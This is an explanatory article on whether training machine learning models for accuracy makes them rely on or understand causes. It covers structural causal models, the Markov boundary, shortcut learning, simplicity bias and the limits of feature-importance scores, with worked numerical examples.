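# Whether training for accuracy gives machine learning models causal understanding

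## What does it mean for a model to rely on causes, or to understand them?

In machine learning, developers fit a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program, or model, takes an input such as a photograph, a medical record or a passage of text and predicts some quantity, called the target. Developers usually judge a model by how often its predictions are right. Researchers disagree about whether a model built to that standard also comes to depend on the causes of the target, and whether it could then count as understanding them. They disagree partly because they use the same words for different things.

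Developers build most models by training for accuracy. They gather examples for which they already know the target, choose a loss (a penalty for wrong predictions), and adjust the model's internal numbers to make the average penalty as small as they can. For a numerical target, a common loss is the squared error, (h(x) − y)², where x is the input, y the true value and h(x) the prediction. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two averages of this penalty. The risk is its expected value over the whole population the examples come from. The empirical risk is its average over the n examples in hand, (1/n) Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Neither average contains a term for what causes what. Developers can compute only the empirical risk, so training reduces that average, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation.

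A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some examples aside before training and test the model on those. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. Developers usually split the examples at random, so the held-out ones come from the same hospitals, cameras and years as the rest. A difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called a distribution shift. Kostin and colleagues imagine moving a skin-cancer predictor between two groups of patients with different skin tones, where one of the symptoms may not indicate the same thing in both groups. High held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee that the predictor will stay accurate after such a move. In the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a fictional student recalls hearing a Professor Ghahramani call the assumption that training and test data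 share one distribution "the big lie in machine learning".

### Causes, interventions and three kinds of question

The usual way to make "cause" precise is a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define one by four ingredients: background variables U that the model leaves unexplained, variables V that it explains, a function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes paᵢ and some of the background noise uᵢ:

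vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

The arrow marks an assignment, which runs one way only.

In a small example with invented numbers, the risk factor C is close contact with a sick person, the disease D is infection, and the symptom S is fever. Each variable is 1 (yes) or 0 (no).

- C ← 1 for half the population, 0 for the other half
- D ← 1 if U_D < 0.1 + 0.2·C, otherwise 0
- S ← D if U_S < 0.9, otherwise 1 − D

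U_D and U_S are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Therefore, 30% of people who had contact are infected, as are 10% of those who did not, or 20% overall. Fever appears in 90% of the infected and 10% of everyone else. If infection is the target, contact is a cause of it and fever is an effect.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Suppose a clinic gives everyone a medicine that eliminates fever, which is do(S = 0). The infection rate stays at 20% because the function for D does not contain S. Among people who have no fever without the medicine, the rate is under 3%. For contact, intervening and observing give the same rate. Keeping everyone apart, do(C = 0), lowers the infection rate to 10%, the same as among people who had no contact anyway.

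In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three kinds. Questions of association concern what we can infer from one observation about another, such as how likely infection is given a fever (here, 69%). Questions of intervention concern what happens if we act, and we write them with the do() notation. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who had contact and fell ill would have escaped infection without the contact. Her illness shows that her U_D was below 0.3, and without contact she would have been ill only if it was below 0.1, so there is a one in three chance that she would have been infected anyway. This differs from the 10% for the population under do(C = 0) because her illness gives us information about her U_D.

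No trial could check the figure of one in three, because nobody can go back in time and remove the same patient's contact. The figure also depends on the exact form of the function for D. If separate noise determined infection with contact and infection without it, every observation and every trial would have the same results as before, but her chance of illness without contact would be one in ten. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps between the three kinds of question are almost universal.

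While conditions stay the same, prediction requires answering only the first kind of question. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the example of storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates. A model might predict births well from a count of storks, but breeding more storks would not raise the birth rate. When conditions change, prediction can also depend on the effects of interventions, because many distribution shifts amount to interventions on the process that produces the data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give moving the objects in an image and adding noise to an input as examples. A change in who gets into the data set does not fit this description naturally.

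### Four claims in one phrase

When someone credits a model with causal understanding, they may be making any of four claims:

- Dependence: the model's output depends on a feature F of the input, so that changing F changes the output.
- Causation: F is a cause of the target in the world.
- Matching steps: the model's internal steps mirror the steps by which the target comes about.
- Causal answers: the model gives right answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

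A model's prediction can depend on a feature that does not cause the outcome. A model that predicts infection from fever alone will output 0.69 for a feverish patient and about 0.03 for anyone else. If the feverish patient takes a medicine that lowers her temperature, the output drops to about 0.03, but her chance of being infected stays the same. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the same kind of example, with a Covid screening model at a hospital door. Cough drops can get a visitor past the model without making the visitor less infectious, whereas vaccination lowers the risk itself. The paper distinguishes these effects by representing the prediction Ŷ and the target Y as separate variables in one causal model. Every feature the model uses is then a cause of Ŷ, but only some are causes of Y.

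A model can depend on a genuine cause and still be unable to answer many causal questions. Suppose a model predicts infection from contact alone, giving a probability of 0.3 with contact and 0.1 without. It gives no way to ask what a fever medicine would do, or whether a particular patient would have stayed well. Its output of 0.1 is also the correct infection risk if we keep people apart, but only because nothing in the example influences both contact and infection.

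Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treating a model's predictions as policy advice goes badly wrong. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, only resistant patients develop hypertension, and physicians prescribe a drug mainly to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not, so a model trained to predict survival would correctly treat the prescription as a sign that a patient is more likely to survive. But if everyone were given the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. The prescription is a cause of survival and the model relies on it, yet anyone who used the model's output to set policy would get even the direction of the effect wrong. The physicians were choosing well, since the drug would have saved only about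 2% of the untreated patients who died.

Whether a model's steps match the causal steps depends on how it computes its outputs, so two models with identical outputs can differ in this respect. Suppose the target is now fever and the input is contact. One model stores two chances of fever, 0.34 for people with contact and 0.18 for people without. Another first works out the chance of infection (0.3 or 0.1) and then converts it into a chance of fever. They agree on every input, but only the two-step model has an internal quantity that stands for infection. If a new strain causes fever less often, a developer can repair the two-step model by changing only the conversion. When the input is an effect of the target, "mirroring" needs more care because the model has to work backwards from effect to cause. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling how the cause produces the effect, then using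 Bayes' rule to calculate how probable the cause is given the effect.

Some writers reserve the word "understanding" for causal answers. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system which learns only from observational data cannot get beyond association, and that any causal reasoning it appears to do must come from regularities in its training data rather than "genuine causal understanding". This conclusion is disputable, partly because written text includes reports of experiments, so it records more than passive observation. The paper also mixes two standards, because it defines the higher kinds of question by their answers and then discounts right answers because of where they came from. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, and none of the four claims settles the matter by definition.

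The phrase "causal feature" causes similar confusion because it can mean either dependence or causation. In research on the internals of neural networks, it usually means a feature that affects the model's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) notes that saying a feature controls a capability is a claim about causal influence within the model. In research on prediction across populations, the phrase refers to causes in the world outside the model. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, for instance, calls the shapes of handwritten digits "causal features" in a task where the target is a label derived from the digit. Fever is a causal feature of the fever-only model in the first sense, even though it does not cause infection.

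### Intended features and shortcuts

A feature can also be right or wrong by a standard that has nothing to do with causes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a set of pictures in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, moons always appear at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. At least three rules can tell the two apart, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or position. All three work on held-out pictures of the same kind, but the pixel rule fails when the sizes vary and the position rule fails when the objects are moved. Most people would say the task is about shape, which makes shape the intended feature. The other two are shortcuts, properties that predict the target in the training data but not once conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly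 in the eye of the beholder".

The intended feature need not be a cause of the target. In handwritten digit recognition, the intended feature is the shape on the page. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a person first intends to write a 7, and this intention produces the movements that produce the image, so the digit's class causes its shape. On this view, a model that reads digits as intended relies on an effect of the target. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) refines this account by identifying the cause as a state of the writer's brain and the label "7" as a coarse summary of the many brain states that would lead to a 7.

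A character in the *Invariant Risk Minimization* dialogue takes the opposite view. The labels in most data sets come from people who wrote down what they saw in the images, so the pixels cause the labels. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) finds neither view accurate and proposes that hidden factors cause both image and label. Much of this disagreement goes away once someone specifies the target variable. Suppose a vandal adds a stroke to a finished 1 so that it looks like a 7. An annotator who sees it afterwards will write "7", although the writer intended a 1. The image is a cause of the annotation and an effect of the intention, and calling both of these the "label" hides the difference. Some data sets leave less room for choice. In an example from the dialogue, the input is an X-ray and the target is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, so nobody produced the target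 by looking at the input.

Machine learning researchers usually call a shortcut a "spurious" feature, but they seldom use the word in a causal sense. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read an initial sample of 65 papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Across the literature, they found researchers objecting to a correlation on four other grounds: it was irrelevant to the task, it failed to carry over to new data, a human would not have used it, or its use would do harm. These grounds can conflict with the causal definition. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide, which correlates with how bright the night is because the phase of the moon affects both. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable enough to use for prediction. Relying on a real cause can also make predictions worse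 in some populations. Fair skin raises the risk of skin cancer where the sun is strong, but a model that relied on it would do worse among people who rarely go outdoors.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Held-out accuracy shows that the model has found something associated with the target in data from one source. In the stars and moons example, that something could be any of three things. Held-out accuracy does not establish any of the four claims.

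Evidence that a model depends on a feature comes from changing the input and watching the output, or from data in which that feature no longer goes along with the others. Many developers rely instead on feature attribution, methods that assign each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Causality for Machine Learning* (2020), a software company's introduction to the field, remarks that two popular attribution tools, LIME and SHAP, give insight into how the model works but not into how the world works. Even their insight into the model is limited. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists statements from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is a claim about the world, that a feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Another concerns only the model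 and says that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score.

Inspecting a model cannot by itself establish what causes what in the world. That takes a randomised trial, or observations combined with defensible assumptions about the causal structure. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs describes a hypothetical bank whose small loans default more often. The reason may be that small businesses fail more often and also borrow less, in which case refusing small loans would achieve little. Inspecting a model trained on both loan size and business size will show that each is related to default, but not which one causes it.

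To establish matching steps, researchers have to examine the model's internals, and how much they can conclude depends on the method they use. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the numbers at some layer of the network predict when the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this association does not show that the layer computes the refusal. If overwriting those numbers changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, though it may not be the only mechanism and the result may not extend to new prompts. An intervention on a single prompt supports a conclusion only about that prompt. To show matching steps, researchers must also state a hypothesis about what the steps are and check that the network responds to changes as the hypothesis predicts.

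Asking a model causal questions directly tests whether it can answer questions of that type correctly. It gives little evidence about whether the model's internal steps match the causal steps in the world. A system that had stored the sentence "fever medicine does not cure the infection" would answer one such question correctly without representing either the fever or the infection inside it.

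## Does minimising prediction error favour the causes of what is predicted?

An ideal learner has unlimited examples from one source and can represent any function, so it makes no mistakes because of a small sample or a badly chosen model. What it learns depends only on what minimises the expected error. Under squared error, the minimiser is the conditional expectation E[Y | X], the average of the target Y among cases with the same values of all the features X. For any other predictor h, the error splits into two parts:

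E[(Y − h(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − h(X))²]

The first part is the same for every h, and the second is zero only if h equals the conditional expectation. Neither part includes causal direction. In the earlier example, where contact causes infection and infection causes fever, the best predictor gives a feverish patient a 79% chance of infection if she had contact and a 50% chance if she did not. It uses both the cause (contact) and the effect (fever) because each adds information about infection that the other lacks.

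### Which features the best predictor uses

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, use such graphs to prove which features an ideal learner needs. Under standard assumptions, the smallest set that reaches the minimum error contains the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. This set is the target's Markov boundary, meaning its smallest Markov blanket. Once these features are known, no other feature adds information about the target. Leaving any of them out raises the error, unless the feature changes only how widely the target varies and not its average.

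The least obvious members of the blanket are the other causes of the predicted variable's effects. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Her glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate she ate, plus 40 if she has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast doesn't affect whether she has diabetes, and in the example the two are statistically independent. Suppose 15% of patients have diabetes and her reading is 129. By Bayes' rule, her chance of having diabetes is 81% if she ate 40 units, 15% if she ate 60, and under 1% if she ate 80. An accurate model has to take breakfast into account because a large one can explain a high reading.

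The blanket also leaves out some real causes. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, a model that already has the patient's blood pressure won't predict strokes any better when it is also told whether the patient takes the drug.

An ideal learner can be given every available feature without harm because it ignores the redundant ones, but redundant features make real learners less accurate. Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 artificial prediction tasks with 1,000 examples each and compared models trained on all features with models trained on only the true blanket. Using only the blanket reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that keeps every feature, but by only 2% for LASSO, a linear method that discards features itself. These gains are not evidence that minimising error favours causes, because the blanket also includes the target's effects.

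### A worked example

The following model has the same structure as an example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, but different amounts of noise. All the noise terms are independent and normally distributed.

- X1 has mean 0 and variance 1
- Y = X1 + e, where e has variance 1
- X2 = Y + n, where n has variance 0.25

X1 is a cause of the target Y, and X2 is an effect of it. Each is also a noisy estimate of Y. X1 misses by e, which has variance 1, and X2 misses by n, which has variance 0.25. The best predictor weights each estimate by one over the variance of its noise, a ratio of 1 to 4, which gives 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2. It misses Y by 0.2·e − 0.8·n, so its expected squared error is 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2.

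| Features used | Best predictor | Error in the training population | Error if X2 reverses sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | X1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect only | 0.89·X2 | 0.22 | 7.33 |
| Both | 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2 | 0.2 | 5.96 |

The effect gets four times the weight of the cause because it is the less noisy estimate. The noise levels in *Invariant Risk Minimization* give the effect even more weight, 0.91 in one training population and 0.95 in the other.

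Suppose the predictors are applied to a population in which X2 has reversed sign, so that X2 = −(Y + n). The predictor that uses both features is now off by 1.6·X1 + 1.8·e + 0.8·n, so its error becomes 2.56 + 3.24 + 0.16 = 5.96. Guessing zero for everyone would give an error of only 2. The cause-only predictor still has an error of 1.0, because X1 produces Y in the same way as before.

If the sign stays the same and only the noise in X2 grows, the damage is much smaller. With noise variance v, the full predictor's error is 0.04 + 0.64·v. This reaches 1.0, the cause-only predictor's error, when v = 1.5, which is six times the training value. If the link between Y and X2 weakens so that X2 becomes a·Y + n, the full predictor remains more accurate as long as a is above roughly a third. If only the distribution of X1 changes, both errors stay the same.

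*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with the same causal structure but different numbers. In the training population, the predictor trained by ordinary error minimisation had an error of 2.86, compared with about 4.01 for the true causal predictor. Its error rose to 9.17 when the effect's dependence on the target reversed sign, and to 13.86 under a stronger reversal. A third change, which tripled the effect's noise and doubled its dependence on the target, gave an error of 8.93. The causal predictor's error stayed near 4.01 throughout.

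### Mild and severe change

Whether an effect of the target is worth using therefore depends on how much its relation to the target will change. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) describe the two extremes for linear models in *Anchor regression*. Ordinary least squares has the lowest error if nothing changes, while the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case error if interventions on the features can be arbitrarily strong but the target is not intervened on. The researchers argue that using the causal coefficients is needlessly cautious when changes are moderate. In the worked example, leaving out X2 would mean accepting five times the error to guard against a reversal that might never happen.

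The kind of change matters as well as its size. Kostin and colleagues analyse a model in which three features shift between populations. A fourth feature is not a cause of the target, and the process that produces it stays the same. Predicting from the target's causes alone gives an error of 1. Adding the fourth feature reduces this to 1/2, however far the other three shift. A feature that is not a cause can therefore be safe to use if the relation the predictor relies on stays the same.

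Predicting from causes alone can also work poorly when some causes are missing from the data. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) consider a target Y = C1 + C2 + noise, where the model sees C2 but not C1. The model also sees X = C1 − C2 + noise, which has no influence on Y but carries information about C1. C1, C2 and both noise terms each have variance 1. A predictor that uses only C2 has an error of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5. If the average of C1 then moves by 2, the error rises to 6 without X but only to 2.5 with it, so using X makes the predictor more robust to this change. If X becomes noisier instead, its advantage disappears once the added noise has a variance of 2. Comparisons on real data sets address how often each kind of change occurs in real populations.

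### When accuracy and causes coincide

Minimising error leads to a causal predictor if the causes determine the target exactly and every other feature predicts it imperfectly. In the worked example, the weight on the cause, X1, is Var(n) / (Var(n) + Var(e)). If Var(e) falls from 1 to 0.01, this weight rises from 0.2 to 0.96. When Var(e) is zero, X1 predicts Y perfectly and X2 adds nothing. By the same formula, all the weight goes to the effect, X2, if it is an exact copy of Y and X1 is an imperfect predictor. If both predict Y perfectly, they have the same prediction error, and the outcome depends on how training searches among equally accurate predictors.

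Minimising prediction error can favour the causes of a target even when they do not fully determine it, provided no other available feature adds information about it. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares three versions of a task in which a model sees an animal's shape and the background colour. When the colour is independent of both the shape and the label, minimising error produces a predictor that uses only shape. When the colour is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, the predictor also uses colour, even with infinite data.

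Developers can sometimes create the favourable case by balancing the data. According to *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), if a shortcut is independent of the label in the data, the best predictor uses only the intended features. This result requires part of the input to be unaffected by the shortcut and to contain all the input's information about the label. The glucose test does not meet this condition. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, but it changes the model's only reading, so the best predictor still takes breakfast into account.

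### Choosing the inputs to block confounding

Someone who wants to know the effect of one particular variable X on the target can choose the model's other inputs with that in mind. In a causal graph, a back-door path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. Along such a path, Z makes X and Y go together even if X does nothing. As *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* explains, a set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that X itself affects. The effect of setting X can then be calculated from purely observational data:

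E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

An accurate model trained on X and Z estimates the first factor, E[Y | X = x, Z = z]. The analyst then sets X to x for everyone, leaves each person's Z unchanged, and averages the predictions. The data must contain every combination of X and Z values.

In the earlier drug example, hypertension blocks the back-door path from the prescription through natural resistance to survival, because physicians based their prescriptions on hypertension. Averaging the predictions of a model trained on both prescription and hypertension would correctly show that giving everyone the drug lowers survival. The same calculation may not give the effect of hypertension, because each variable needs its own check against the graph.

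The criterion can also require a less accurate model. To learn the effect of X1 in the worked example, an analyst must leave out X2, because X1 affects it. Leaving it out raises the error from 0.2 to 1.0, but the coefficient on X1 rises from 0.2 to 1, the true effect of X1.

### How well algorithms then recover effects

The back-door formula assumes that the model has learned the conditional expectation correctly. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, tested how well the standard algorithms of the time met that assumption. They measured each feature's learned effect as the average slope of the model's predictions as that feature changed. In their main simulation, feature x1 had a true effect of 1 on the target and x2 had none, but the two features had a correlation of 0.9. They trained each model on 1,000 examples.

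Random forests, which average many decision trees, attributed more of x1's effect to x2 than the other methods did. Each split in a tree considers only a random subset of the features, so when x1 is not in the subset, the tree uses x2 instead. Elastic net, a linear method, misattributed the next largest share. It penalises large coefficients, and spreading an effect over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than assigning it all to one. Boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, also misattributed some of the effect. A neural network without regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its data too closely) recovered both effects almost exactly. When Pichler and Hartig trained the network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, it showed a bias similar to that of random forests and elastic net.

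Even the unregularised network needed far more training to separate the two features than to predict reasonably well. A developer who stopped training when the predictions stopped improving might therefore get a model that predicts well but estimates the features' effects wrongly. With 100 features and as few as 50 examples, every machine learning method gave biased estimates of the effects.

Pichler and Hartig also simulated a study of lung cancer. One set of models used smoking, diet and lung volume, while the other left out lung volume because including it would distort the estimated effect of smoking. The models with all three features predicted better in a second observational study, but those without lung volume predicted better in a simulated randomised trial, where the correlations among the features had changed. Pichler and Hartig conclude that the choice of features mattered more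 than whether they tuned an algorithm for prediction or for estimating effects. But they chose the features using a causal graph they already knew, and their main simulations had only linear effects. They showed that some accurate models can estimate effects once someone has supplied the causal structure.

### Why feature importance is not the effect of acting

Feature-importance scores usually come from models whose inputs nobody chose this way. One simple score is the rise in error when a developer leaves a feature out and retrains. In the worked example, leaving out the effect X2 raises the error by 0.8, while leaving out the cause X1 raises it by only about 0.02. Yet setting X2 by hand does not change Y, while raising X1 by one unit raises Y by one unit. Each score correctly measures how much its feature adds to prediction when the other feature is available.

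*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) compares feature importance with the effect of intervening in five small causal graphs. It measures importance with a version of SHAP, which averages how much a feature changes the prediction across different sets of other features. An effect of the target scores high, although changing it would not change the target. So does a variable that the target and another feature both influence. In a chain X1 → X2 → Y, X1 scores low because the model already has X2, but changing X1 would have a large effect on Y. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) likewise found that random forests and neural networks could give low importance to variables that correlated strongly with the outcome, so a low score does not prove that a variable is irrelevant.

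The direction of a score can also mislead. In the glucose example, Martin and Haufe find that carbohydrate intake gets a negative score, as though a large breakfast protected against diabetes. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate a company that predicts which subscribers will renew. Their model associates bug reports with more renewals and discounts with fewer. In the simulation, however, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and a discount slightly raises the chance of it. The associations arise because customers who need the product both report more bugs and renew more often, while sales staff give the largest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. The model correctly estimates the effect of the regional economy, because the economy varies independently of the other features and of any unmeasured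 influences on renewal.

Advertising also looks useful in this model, though it has no effect on renewal. The data can correct this mistake because they include everything that determines advertising spending. Dillon and colleagues predict both spending and renewal from those variables, then test whether the unexplained part of one is related to the unexplained part of the other, and find no evidence of an effect. The same adjustment would not fix the result for bug reports, because the company has no measure of how much each customer needs the product. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some importance scores can be interpreted causally, but only if the model approximates the conditional expectation well and the user has specified the causal graph correctly.

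In images, the scores may not even show which features a model has learned to use. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark, since they became less accurate when it was no longer more common on dogs. But five popular attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance they gave the watermarked area, while its presence in the test image explained more than 45%.

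## When a shortcut and the intended feature both work, which does training pick?

In practice, developers train a network by gradient descent, which improves one set of weights step by step rather than searching all possible functions for the one with the lowest error. The weights are the internal numbers that turn an input into a prediction, and they start as small random values. Developers calculate how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. When a shortcut and the intended feature both predict the target well, the network first learns to use whichever lowers the loss faster, and it often continues to rely more on that one.

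### Why the easier feature wins early

In a small invented example, every case has a label y of +1 or −1, and the input holds two numbers that both reveal it: a shortcut equal to 3y and an intended feature equal to y. The model multiplies these numbers by weights w₁ and w₂, which start at zero, and adds the results. Its prediction is therefore p·y, where p = 3w₁ + w₂, and its squared error is (1 − p)². Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature and to the error that remains:

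- change in w₁ ∝ 3·(1 − p)
- change in w₂ ∝ 1·(1 − p)

The prediction then multiplies w₁ by 3 again, so the shortcut's contribution to p grows nine times as fast as the intended feature's. As p approaches 1, the error shrinks and both weights stop changing. By then the shortcut contributes 0.9 and the intended feature 0.1, although the intended feature alone could have brought p to 1. In a population where the shortcut reverses sign, p becomes −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so every prediction has the wrong sign.

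*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same process in neural networks. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes little to later training steps, so the network doesn't learn the example's other features. The paper illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separates the classes, the network learns a boundary that uses both horizontal and vertical position. Shifting the points slightly makes horizontal position sufficient, and the network then ignores vertical position.

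The size of the head start depends on both how strong the shortcut is and how often it holds. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved this for a network with two layers of weights in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. Early in training, the intended feature's contribution grows with the square of its magnitude. With two equally common classes, the shortcut's contribution grows with its squared magnitude times 2α − 1, where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derived a condition with the same factor for very wide networks in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. For the network to learn the shortcut faster than the intended feature, the shortcut must be about 1.1 times as strong if it agrees with the label 95% of the time, and twice as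 strong if it agrees 75% of the time.

For a while, such a network does worse than chance on the exceptions, the examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class. The intended feature may catch up later, but Yang and colleagues also proved that it can fail to when exceptions are rare. The outcome depends on how noisy each feature is relative to its magnitude. If the shortcut has a tenth of the intended feature's relative noise, then at a certain point early in training the intended feature contributes at most about 0.14 to a prediction that should be 1.

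Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about which feature training favours in the longer run. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. The intended feature is whether two inputs differ, and the shortcut has a simpler, linear relation to the label. The shortcut eventually suppresses the intended feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) treats parts of a network as competing strategies. In its model, the randomness of small batches favours intended features, while computing each step from the full data set favours shortcuts. The papers make different simplifying assumptions, so their results need not contradict each other, but small batches clearly do not always prevent shortcut learning.

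### Predictive features and available ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions even when more complicated ones would predict as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strong this bias can be. They used images in which one half was a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST collection and the other was a small photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class.

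They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs, then randomly replaced either the digit or the photograph in each test image. Replacing the photograph had no effect on the predictions, while replacing the digit made them unrelated to the original class. Yet one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The digit was also a slightly better predictor than the photograph, so this experiment does not fully separate simplicity from predictive power. Shah and colleagues separated them in a second experiment, which gave networks 50 numbers. The sign of one number predicted the class with at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 determined the class perfectly, but the two classes alternated across seven bands of values. The networks used only the noisy number and reached about 95% accuracy on held-out data, while networks trained on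 just the other 49 reached 100%. Gradient descent had therefore failed to minimise even ordinary held-out error, and a search over batch sizes and other training settings did not help.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a feature that earlier work often conflated. Predictivity is the probability that the feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They made a feature more available by amplifying it, for example by enlarging or repeating it, and less available by passing it through extra nonlinear transformations that the network would have to undo.

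Even the statistically best classifier would give some weight to an informative shortcut, so the researchers measured bias as how much more the network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. The intended feature in their artificial data was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, networks relied on it too much. When it was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. In tests where the shortcut was 64 times larger and right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased towards it.

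Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it. The invented example above is linear and still favours the larger feature, but only because both features predict perfectly, which means that many combinations of weights give zero error. If each feature had its own noise, a linear model would have a single best set of weights, and enough training would reach it regardless of the features' sizes.

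Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour predicted the class. A standard image network relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the class better. This may partly explain why networks often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object.

### Exceptions and model size

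Exceptions to the shortcut create some pressure to learn the intended feature, because a network that uses only the shortcut gets them wrong. But a large network can memorise the exceptions instead. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on CelebA, a data set of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was a shortcut because few of the men were blond. The researchers split the data into four groups by hair colour and gender, gave the smaller groups extra weight in training, and recorded the highest error among the four groups.

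The narrowest version of their network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As they widened it, its training error fell to zero and its average test error also fell, but its worst-group error rose above 60%. The widest networks correctly classified every blond man in the training set but misclassified most new ones.

A simulation with 3,000 examples suggests why. The shortcut held for 90% of them, so a network using it had to memorise only 300 exceptions. The intended feature was much noisier, so relying on it would have left more to memorise. Among solutions that fit all the training data, gradient descent tends to find those that require less memorising, which here meant using the shortcut. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions and has to find a pattern that covers them too.

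Larger models did worse only under certain conditions. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups in the simulation equally large, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error. Discarding examples from the larger groups also worked. A large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5% of the total, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. Without the extra weight on small groups, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

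Developers often use regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, to limit memorising. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that such a penalty can itself create dependence on a shortcut. They study linear regression where the shortcut correlates with the intended feature but adds no information once that feature is known. To measure dependence, they replace the intended feature with an unrelated one and check whether the model's output still varies with the original label.

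With no penalty and enough examples, the model's expected dependence on the shortcut is zero. With a penalty, the shortcut receives some weight, for the same reason that elastic net misattributed effects between correlated features. Bombari and Mondelli prove that at the penalty with the lowest held-out loss, dependence on the shortcut is positive and still rising as the penalty increases. Tuning the penalty for held-out accuracy therefore produces a model that uses the shortcut to some extent.

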